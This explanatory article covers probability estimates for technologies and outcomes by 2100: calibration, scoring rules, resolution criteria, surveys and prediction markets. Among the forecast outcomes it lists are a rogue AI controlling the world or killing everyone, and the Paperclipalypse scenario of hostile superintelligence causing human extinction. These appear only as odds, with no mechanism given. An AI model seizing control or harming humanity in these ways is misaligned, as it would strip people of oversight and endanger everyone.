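# Odds on the year 2100: informal and calibrated probability estimates for far-future technologies

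## What does it mean to call something 30% likely by 2100?

Forecasts about the year 2100 often come as percentages. Pollsters, AI researchers, users of forecasting websites and people who keep their own lists of predictions have published odds that by then AI will have brought about a utopia, biologists will have engineered new organisms, or humanity will have built structures the size of planets. Most of these odds are informal, meaning that nobody has set a rule for deciding whether the event happened, nobody will score the forecast, or both.

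Other forecasters work under stricter conditions. They answer questions with written rules, mostly about the coming months or years, and an organiser scores their answers once the outcome is known. Weather forecasters pioneered the practice, which has since spread to politics, economics and technology. After several hundred questions, a forecaster has a track record that other people can use to judge how far to trust that person's "30%".

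### Degrees of belief

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is. One old answer is that it is a frequency, so the probability of heads is the share of heads in a series of tosses. That suits an insurer with thousands of similar drivers to count, but it doesn't work for an event that can happen only once. If a coin is only ever tossed once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) calls this "the problem of the single case". Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted the consequence and held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one individual.

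The year 2100 will also come only once. A frequentist could group "someone builds a space elevator by 2100" with similar events, but it is unclear which ones. Large engineering projects, space technologies and things engineers once called possible in principle would each give a different frequency. This is known as the reference class problem. A man who wants to know his chance of reaching 80 faces the same problem if he is a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, because the share who reach 80 differs among males, non-smokers and philosophy professors.

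The other answer, and the one that makes sense of odds on 2100, is that a probability is a degree of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. A person believes in an event to degree 30% if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. This definition is awkward to apply when people refuse to bet, find a range of prices acceptable, or would have no use for the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Later philosophers therefore speak of the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would bet. This also covers people who expect to be dead in 2100.

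Degrees of belief have to be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 30% to an event and 60% to its not happening, and sells a ticket that pays £1 on each outcome, priced at 30p and 60p. An opponent can buy both tickets for 90p and collect £1 whatever happens. A critic can check a list of odds for 2100 for this kind of inconsistency today. Such checks don't exclude much, though, since someone who gives the event 1% and its failure 99% passes, as does someone who reverses the two numbers.

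The outcome won't settle which of them was right to be so confident, either. If the event happens, the person who said 30% can point out that events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes each outcome as a single draw from a distribution that nobody observes, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. As a rough calculation, if ten independent events each have a 70% chance, six occurrences would be hardly more surprising than seven. With a hundred such events, the count will usually land within about five of 70, and a count of 60 would start to cast doubt on the 70% forecast.

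### Questions that somebody can settle

People have to agree on what the outcomes were before they can count them. The statement "there is a 30% chance of designer organisms by 2100" might read as a forecast because it has a date and a number, but it doesn't define which organisms would count.

Readers could already disagree about whether the forecast of designer organisms has come true, and they could still disagree in 2099. On 1 July 2026 the University of Minnesota, in *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, announced SpudCell, which its researchers had assembled entirely from non-living chemical components and which feeds, grows and divides. But its makers wrote on the Hoover Institution's website, "We do not claim to have created life", and added that the cell cannot yet build its own ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. Scientific American reported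 that something in the cell breaks after five generations, and that some experts think it is not so close to life after all.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will scientists successfully create a synthetic cell from chemically synthesized components* (2025) concerns nearly the same technology, with a deadline of 1 January 2035. To count, a cell must consist entirely of chemically synthesised components, with nothing extracted from natural cells. It must have an active metabolism, divide into viable offspring and survive in a defined medium under standard culture conditions. The organisers list the evidence they will accept, such as peer-reviewed journals and announcements by recognised research institutions, and they exclude protocells that lack any of these life processes. Biologists can therefore investigate specific questions, such as where SpudCell's ribosomes came from and whether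 its later generations are viable, instead of arguing over the word "life".

Written rules of this sort, which decide whether a forecast event has happened, are called *resolution criteria*. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, tells question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, and say what should happen if that source stops publishing. It also recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria had been met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what decline means. A question about whether the country will drop from first place in the International Monetary Fund's yearly GDP table before 2050 passes, but it is narrower than what most people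 wanted to know, so Metaculus suggests asking several such questions about one large theme.

Careful wording reduces disputes but doesn't eliminate them. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that they needed an arbiter because "regularly" and "restaurant" were both open to argument. Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, has a much more elaborate question, *Will a fully synthetic, functional multicellular organism be created* before 2040, which stood at 27% in May 2025. At least 30% of the organism's genome must be new to nature, two independent groups must validate the result, and the organism must reproduce. One commenter noticed that the makers of such organisms might deliberately leave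 them unable to reproduce, for safety. Even a major success would then resolve as No, unless the question's author used the discretion they had reserved. Bosse and colleagues report that even on Metaculus, about 8% of questions have been annulled.

The organisers announced from the start that they would not score RAND's question, so forecasts on it are informal odds even though its resolution criteria are excellent.

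### Calibration and discrimination

With many resolved questions, we can connect probability as a degree of belief to probability as a frequency. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The statistician A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the definition that forecasters still use. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, of the events to which they assign 30%, 30% occur in the long run, and likewise for every other probability they assign.

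In the invented example below, three forecasters assess the same 100 events, of which 30 happen.

| Forecaster | Probability stated | Number of events | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Cleo | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Cleo | 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Ana and Ben are perfectly calibrated. Cleo is calibrated at low probabilities but overconfident at high ones, where things she called 90% likely happened 60% of the time.

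Ana didn't study any of the questions. She gave all hundred the same probability, the *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have resolved Yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so a user who answered 30% to every one would be close to calibrated without telling anyone which events to expect. Ana lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that won't. Ben and Cleo both have it. They sorted the events into the same two groups, but Cleo gave one group the wrong probability.

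Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of expertise. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the extreme example that anyone can look impressively calibrated by forecasting coin flips at 50%. Since 1998, mathematicians have known of a procedure that guarantees calibrated weather forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does and without any knowledge of meteorology. A forecaster's own confidence doesn't help either, because Dawid proved that anyone whose degrees of belief are consistent with each other must expect to be well calibrated, including those who turn out not to be.

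### Scoring a forecast

A score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. The most common is the *Brier score*, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(*f* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0.25 either way, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) treats that score as the sign of an uninformed forecast. The Metaculus question *By July 1, 2016 will a 'biohacker' create a new life form* also required the organism to find its way into the wild. The 98 forecasters together put the chance at 11%, and no such thing happened, so their score was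 0.11² = 0.0121. That is a good score, but there was never much doubt that the answer would be No.

Over the 100 invented events, Ana's average score is 0.21, Ben's is 0.15 and Cleo's is 0.186. Ana is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between likely and unlikely events. Cleo does, roughly, and this improves her score by more than her miscalibration worsens it. She sorted the events as Ben did, so her score is his 0.15 plus a penalty of 0.036 for the 40% of her forecasts at the high end, which were off by 30 percentage points (0.4 × 0.3² = 0.036).

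*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives a similar example. It rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecaster's ten probabilities scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double those on today's scale, where they would be 0.095 and 0.21. He reported that some of the first criticism came from meteorologists who were disillusioned to find how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

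The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Reversing its sign turns it into a penalty, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. The two scores then compare as follows.

| Probability stated | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
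|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no ceiling, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. The difference matters for long-range forecasts because many of them concern outcomes that people consider very unlikely. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, even though the first person thought the event ten times as likely. Their logarithmic penalties differ more, at 4.6 and 6.9.

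Brier's worry in 1950 was that forecasters would hedge, or play the system, and put down something other than what they believed because it scored better. A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation: forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. Take someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and wonders what number *q* to announce. By their own lights they will score (1 − *q*)² with probability 0.3 and *q*² with probability 0.7, so the Brier score they expect is

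0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.3)²

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event and doesn't depend on *q*. The other term is zero when *q* is 0.3 and positive everywhere else. Announcing 10% or 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, 30% is also the best probability to announce.

Without the square, the rule no longer rewards honest forecasts. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected score is 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q*, or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best by announcing 0%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities is improper too, despite its intuitive appeal. They also warn against comparing scores from different sets of questions. A forecaster of sports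 results may have a better Brier score than a forecaster of rare disasters simply because there are more data about sport.

### Crowds, superforecasters and markets

Published odds often come from many people. Combining their forecasts into one is called *aggregation*, and the choice of method can change the result a lot. If five people say 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is about 21%.

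A *superforecaster* is someone selected for a top record in scored forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a competition that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s. Each year, the winning team picked the best 2% of its volunteers and had them work together. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that these people stayed accurate two years in a row, whereas a group that had just been lucky would be expected to slip back towards the average. *Domain experts* are specialists in the subject of a question, who may or may not have a forecasting record.

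In a *prediction market*, many people buy and sell contracts that, like de Finetti's ticket, pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 27 cents, one can read the price as a probability of 27%.

### Forecasts without outcomes

All of these tests need outcomes, and forecasts for 2100 don't have any yet, even when the questions have good resolution criteria. In January 2025, a group of 56 forecasters gave 51% to Metaculus' *By the year 2100, will any jurisdiction enforce requirements for all births*, which asks whether genetic engineering of every newborn will become compulsory anywhere. The question has a date and a testable event, but its answer may be 74 years away. A forecast of 51% will then score either 0.24 or 0.26, which will be almost no evidence of whether 51% was a sensible number in 2025.

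Checking whether events called 30% likely by 2100 happen 30% of the time would take roughly a hundred resolved questions that are reasonably independent, and questions about 2100 are not. If AI greatly accelerated science in the 2040s, synthetic animals, space elevators and much longer lives might all arrive together, and a hundred questions would provide only about as much information as a few independent ones.

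Open Philanthropy looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that they rarely included probabilities. As far as it could tell, nobody connected with the best-known of these forecasting studies had ever gone back to check the results. The superforecasters' tournament is much better documented, but most of its questions ran for one to six months. The available evidence about anyone who gives odds on 2100 now is their record on shorter questions, and it is not yet known how much of the skill behind that record remains when the horizon grows from six months to 74 years.

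## How are informal odds produced and passed on?

Nobody can check odds on 2100 against the outcome yet, so the next best test is to look at where they came from. Some people give odds after years of research, while others answer an interviewer on the spot. Either way, the result is a percentage, and its explanation tends to get lost as people repeat it.

### Where the numbers come from

Many odds come from personal lists in blogs and forum posts. The writer chooses and answers the questions, and risks little more than embarrassment if the answers are wrong. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) is more careful than most. It borrows many questions from Manifold and gives them deadlines, often with detailed resolution criteria. *Most important century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes, gives odds for "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a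 qualitatively different future: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Because the forecast includes a figure for 2036, readers will get a little evidence of its accuracy long before 2100.

Some forums collect their members' odds in one place. *Forecasting thread existential risk* invited people to post their probabilities of an existential catastrophe, one that causes human extinction or destroys humanity's long-term potential. One participant pointed out that Metaculus shows only a combined forecast, whereas a thread shows who gave each forecast. People can also read earlier forecasts before posting their own, so the later ones may not be independent.

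Authors usually put more work into a table of odds that they publish in a book. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He argued for these numbers at length and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They are still one person's judgment, and the period they cover ends in 2120.

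Community surveys gather more people but ask less of each. LessWrong, an online community interested in reasoning and AI, has asked its members how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. A smaller survey posted there, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, was run to check a claim its author had made in an argument, that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would put the probability of a certain kind of AI disaster above 10%. The median answers to two questions about existential risk from AI were 20% and 30%. No respondent listed DeepMind, one of the five organisations, as their affiliation.

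The result of such a survey depends heavily on who answers it. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 audience members afterwards gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went on unimpeded. A month earlier, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* had found a median of 25% among 59 respondents for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The two surveys differed in their questions as well as their respondents. Commenters on the leaders' survey questioned the claim that "leaders and key thinkers" agreed, because the respondents were attending the same event and some may have read its discussion papers first.

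Metaculus awards users points for good forecasts, but nobody would be left to award points for correctly predicting human extinction by 2100. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that the site therefore asks users to answer its extinction question "in good faith". The incentive is weak even if humanity survives. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put a 6% chance on Metaculus still existing in 2100, 1% on a given user being alive, and perhaps 15% on that user still caring about the result. Together, these give a chance of about one in 10,000.

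Traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* forecast what other people would say in surveys. P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a similar disaster. The market's price was 19% at one point. Its creator was to average the surveys, leaving out any with serious flaws, and considered polling random people at a machine-learning conference if nobody ran one.

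Interviewers also ask public figures for their p(doom). In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalls an exchange between a New York Times journalist and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant a 0% chance of AI causing extinction, she replied, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was not zero, maybe 15%.

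### A forum list for 2100, line by line

In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posted a "very tentative" forecast of the state of the world at the end of 2100.

| Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|
| The world has changed about as much as it did between 1946 and 2023, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| The future is good for humans but contains another moral disaster, such as mass abuse of digital minds | 6% |
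| People have aligned AI with their aims and have "a really great future" | 5% |
| A dictatorship that began with deliberate misuse of AI controls the world | 4% |
| A rogue AI has killed everyone | 1% |
| Everyone is dead for another reason | 2% |

The odds add up to 100%, so the list is consistent. In the first line, the writer even includes a threshold, giving growth of more than 30% a year as an example of explosive growth. But a nuclear war that kills two billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild has no clear place in the list. It would hardly resemble the change between 1946 and 2023, and it doesn't fit the other lines.

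The second line confused a reader, who asked what was happening to humans in "the 8%" of cases where a rogue AI ruled and people were still alive. The reader had evidently subtracted the 1% for extinction from the 9%, but the list adds up to 100% only if the two figures are counted separately.

The difference between the 6% and 5% outcomes is a moral judgment. The writer lists widespread factory farming as an example of a moral disaster, but people today disagree about whether it is one. A clairvoyant who could see every farm in 2100 still couldn't say which of the two outcomes had happened. The dictatorship outcome depends on somebody's intentions, which historians might dispute.

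The last line includes extinction through "some other AI scenario", so the listed probability of AI-caused extinction is between 1% and 3%. If doom means extinction from any cause, the writer's p(doom) is 3%. Adding rule by a rogue AI or a dictator raises it to 16%, and adding the moral disasters raises it to 22%. The writer also estimated a 28% chance of an existential disaster due to AI within a century of a certain kind of AI arriving by 2070, so the disaster could come as late as 2170. Another reader asked whether the numbers were subjective guesses. The writer had already said it was unclear how seriously to take them, because forecasting more than 75 years ahead is very hard.

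Informal odds can change quickly. In a list of technologies on LessWrong, the writer gave a 1–5% chance that by 2100 a company worth at least $100 million would make reversible computers, which save energy by being able to undo their own steps. Another user asked how these differed from quantum computers, which are mostly reversible and which the writer had given 15–25%. The writer then raised the odds on reversible computing in general to 50–90%.

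### What gets lost on the way

Conditions are easy to drop when an estimate is repeated. Ren and Khoja imagine that the world decides in 2045 to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun. They give a 75% chance that credible forecasters would be at least 95% sure that a swarm capturing 1% of the Sun's energy could be in place before 2055. Shortening this to "75% for a Dyson swarm by 2055" turns a judgment about what people could do into a prediction that they will do it.

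The most widely reported odds on extinction by 2100 come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median estimate of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The question counted humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000. Soon after the results came out, Melton reported them under the headline *Phew! The Odds of Human Extinction by 2100 Do Not Exceed 6%!*, which presented the experts' median as a maximum, although at least half of the experts had answered 6% or more. For extinction through AI alone, about one participant in twenty gave 37% or more.

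Dates can be misreported too. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference page, lists the tournament as starting in 2023 and still running, but it ran from June to October 2022.

Karger remembers one XPT expert writing that they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book. A superforecaster objected that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. A list that puts Ord's estimates beside the XPT experts' median therefore counts some of Ord's opinion twice, though the two figures may look independent. The figures also measure different things, because Ord would count a permanent tyranny that left everyone alive as an existential catastrophe, but it would not be extinction. The journal review *Extinction of the human species* uses the two terms interchangeably and describes Ord's table as an assessment of risks of human extinction.

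Results from surveys of AI researchers have also changed as they were repeated. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, carefully cites one survey's median of about 5% for "extremely bad outcomes like human extinction". Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes to 2,788 researchers a "5-14% median extinction risk by 2100". This version leaves out the other bad outcomes, adds a deadline, and gives a range for the median, which is a single number. Another entry on the site, *Survey of AI researchers*, summarises Wikipedia's article on p(doom), which in turn collects surveys and public statements. The entry's credibility rating of three out of five applies to Wikipedia as a publisher, not to the quality of the surveys.

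An earlier survey of the same kind led to the claim that "half of us" in machine learning see at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from their work. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubted that the data supported this. About half of the respondents gave such odds, but only 17% of the researchers contacted responded.

### Beard, Rowe and Fox on the methods

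Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, which for them includes the collapse of civilisation. About 45% of their sources, including every source that discussed AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. They then rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Four of the methods are relevant to informal odds.

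| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey that pools opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation from a group | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are themselves informal expert judgments. The best-rated method in the table includes the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons, and answer again. Beard and colleagues want researchers to use it more, but they don't think a calculation is always better than an opinion. Two sets of researchers applied the same simple model to the risk that a laboratory accident with modified influenza would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

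Beard and colleagues mainly object that people offer individual opinions with so little support. They cite the astronomer Martin Rees and the economist Nicholas Stern among those who gave odds of human extinction without clear reasoning. Rees also wrote that our civilisation's chances of surviving the century were "no better than fifty-fifty", and a public spreadsheet of such estimates records this upper limit as 50%. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of those who published odds mentioned having had any. Beard and colleagues suspect that researchers leave out their doubts and reasoning partly to protect their reputations. Admitting doubt may make them seem less credible, and setting out their reasoning gives critics something to attack.

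In a reply introduced by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, the institute's Seth Baum argued that rigorous methods are harder for small groups to use. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Beard and colleagues accept this trade-off but say that the field could easily improve both rigor and ease of use.

### Different answers without new evidence

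How someone asks for a probability can change the answer, even when the respondent has learned nothing new about the event. The XPT's organisers found an extreme case when they surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, and Karger wondered at first whether the tournament had been worth the trouble.

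The researchers then drew again from the same pool of people, using a different form. It gave ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Respondents had to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each disaster.

| Risk by 2100 | Answer in per cent | The same as | Answer as "1 in X" |
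|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

The medians fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. This may be partly due to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a further survey, the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number on offer. Karger thinks these people may have had no idea of the right magnitude, or may have wanted to say that the risk was very low, whatever the scale.

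The researchers changed the examples and the format at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A commenter on the announcement proposed giving one group the rare events as percentages and another group more common events, such as rolling a five, as "1 in X". The format alone can mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

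When Karger described the experiment, nobody had tried it on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected them to be less susceptible, because most of the experts had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect would matter. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction fell only a thousandfold, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

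Reference points can also improve an answer. Karger asked the interviewer for the chance that a given American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can test a method of asking about stings against death records, but no such records exist for extinction, so we can't tell from the experiment whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is closer to the truth.

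People have trouble with very small probabilities in general. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, explains that they usually treat an unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but overrate it once somebody asks them to think about it. Extremely low odds also require great confidence in the reasoning behind them, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show. If *X* is a disaster and *A* means that the argument about it is sound, then

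P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the disaster's probability given a mistake is one in a thousand, its overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million therefore needs an argument that is almost certainly free of mistakes, and it is hard to see how anyone could have such an argument about the next 74 years.

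Adding detail to a scenario can raise people's estimates of its probability when it should lower them. This is an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the break would occur in every case where both events did. Similarly, "AI discovers a new material and engineers use it to build a space elevator by 2100" can't be more likely than "someone builds a space elevator by 2100", even though it makes a better story.

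Forecasters can guard against this by estimating each step and multiplying. *Forecasting and prediction* describes how Eli Lifland split existential risk from misaligned AI before 2100 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. His odds of 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95% multiply to about 35%. Small changes to the steps can change this result a lot. If every step were ten percentage points lower, each would still be more likely than not, but the product would be about 16%. Beard and colleagues point out that, for a group, multiplying the median answers for the separate steps can also give a very different result from the median answer to the whole question.

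### The case for rough numbers

People who refuse to give numbers still have to plan for the future. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) notes that policies on nuclear waste, climate change and population often rest on unstated assumptions about the long term, and argues that people should state them so that others can criticise them. Words such as "likely" make this criticism difficult because two people can agree on the word but have different probabilities in mind.

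Friedman, Baker and colleagues recall that a military report to President Kennedy gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed in 1961, a "fair chance" of success. The report's author, David Gray, meant that the chances were not too good, but Kennedy thought they were favourable. Friedman and colleagues also took numerical forecasts about world politics whose outcomes they knew and rounded them to the coarser categories that ordinary words express. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate.

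The same ambiguity affects predictions for 2100. Gizmodo published a list of ten advanced technologies whose author was "reasonably confident" that most, if not all, would exist by then. If that means a 90% chance for each, and the ten are independent, the chance of getting all of them is about 35%. If it means 70%, the chance is under 3%. Khan's 15% may be a poor estimate, but it was useful because it avoided this ambiguity. Without it, listeners could have assumed that an optimist about AI agreed with the superforecasters, whose estimate was about forty times lower.

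Karger recommends using the disagreement instead of choosing a side. Someone weighing a policy can do the calculation twice, once with the superforecasters' figure for human extinction from AI, about 0.3%, and once with the experts' 3%. If the policy looks worthwhile both times, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. But in economist Matt Clancy's study of whether faster science is good for the world, many results depended on which group's forecasts he used.

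## What odds have been put on an AI utopia and other outcomes of advanced AI?

The odds of an AI utopia depend partly on what counts as one. Forecasters have put odds on two descriptions of a very good future with AI. One is Singularia, a scenario two computer scientists sketched in a blog post, and the other is the answer "extremely good" in a series of surveys of AI researchers. Neither has a deadline of 2100.

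### Five worlds

In *Five Worlds of AI*, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak describe five ways AI might develop. In AI-Fizzle, progress soon stalls and AI disappoints people, much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI starts a revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. People still use it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good, for instance by reducing poverty. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, and many people lose their jobs while a tiny elite grows rich.

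In the Singularia and Paperclipalypse scenarios, AIs no longer need human data or hardware to improve, and they come to resemble an alien civilisation. In Singularia, they act like "benevolent gods" and lead people to an "AI utopia" of unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent to humans, and humans go extinct.

Aaronson and Barak chose not to give probabilities, but forecasters on Metaculus have given them in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which is due to resolve in 2050. Manifold has two play-money markets that run until 2150. The first is *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, which Manifold's moderators will settle. The second is *Which AI future will we get?*, which its author intends to settle personally. The table gives the odds in the second market after 55 people had traded and again after 69 had.

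| World | Metaculus, 230 forecasters | Manifold, moderators decide | Manifold, author decides, 55 traders | Manifold, author decides, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 9% | 30% |

The odds on Singularia range from 19% to 38%. If Futurama also counts as a utopia, the combined odds are 47% on Metaculus and between 55% and 74% on Manifold.

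The Manifold author's market moved a long way while only 14 people joined it. Metaculus was steadier, and none of its three leading worlds had moved by more than three percentage points when it had 245 forecasters. The Manifold author admits that it is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use the market's probabilities as a guide when choosing the answer. Traders can therefore win by guessing what other traders will think, whatever AI does. In the moderators' market, when one trader asked why anyone would bet, another answered that the price might rise.

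It is also unclear how a moderator in 2150, or anyone else, could choose between the worlds. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people could see Futurama where others see AI-Dystopia, just as people disagree today about whether modern technology has mainly lifted billions out of poverty or entrenched inequality. On Metaculus, Futurama and AI-Dystopia together have more than half of the probability. When the physicist John Preskill asked which world has everybody becoming a cyborg, Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether people consider such a life heaven, hell or neither. Humanity could also pass from one world to another, so 20% for Singularia in 2050 isn't a forecast for 2100.

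In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson puts the odds of the worst case, superintelligent AI destroying all humans, at 2%. He jokes that he used "a rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of the odds his friends in the rationalist community might consider sane (about 50%) and the odds his other friends might (about 0.1%), which is about 2.2%. He was more interested in making people doubt that they knew what would count as "AI doom" than in the number.

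### What AI researchers expect

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016 (21% of the researchers it contacted), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. People with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to take part, because nobody knows the views of those who didn't answer. Grace and colleagues also note that expertise in AI research doesn't make their respondents experts in forecasting.

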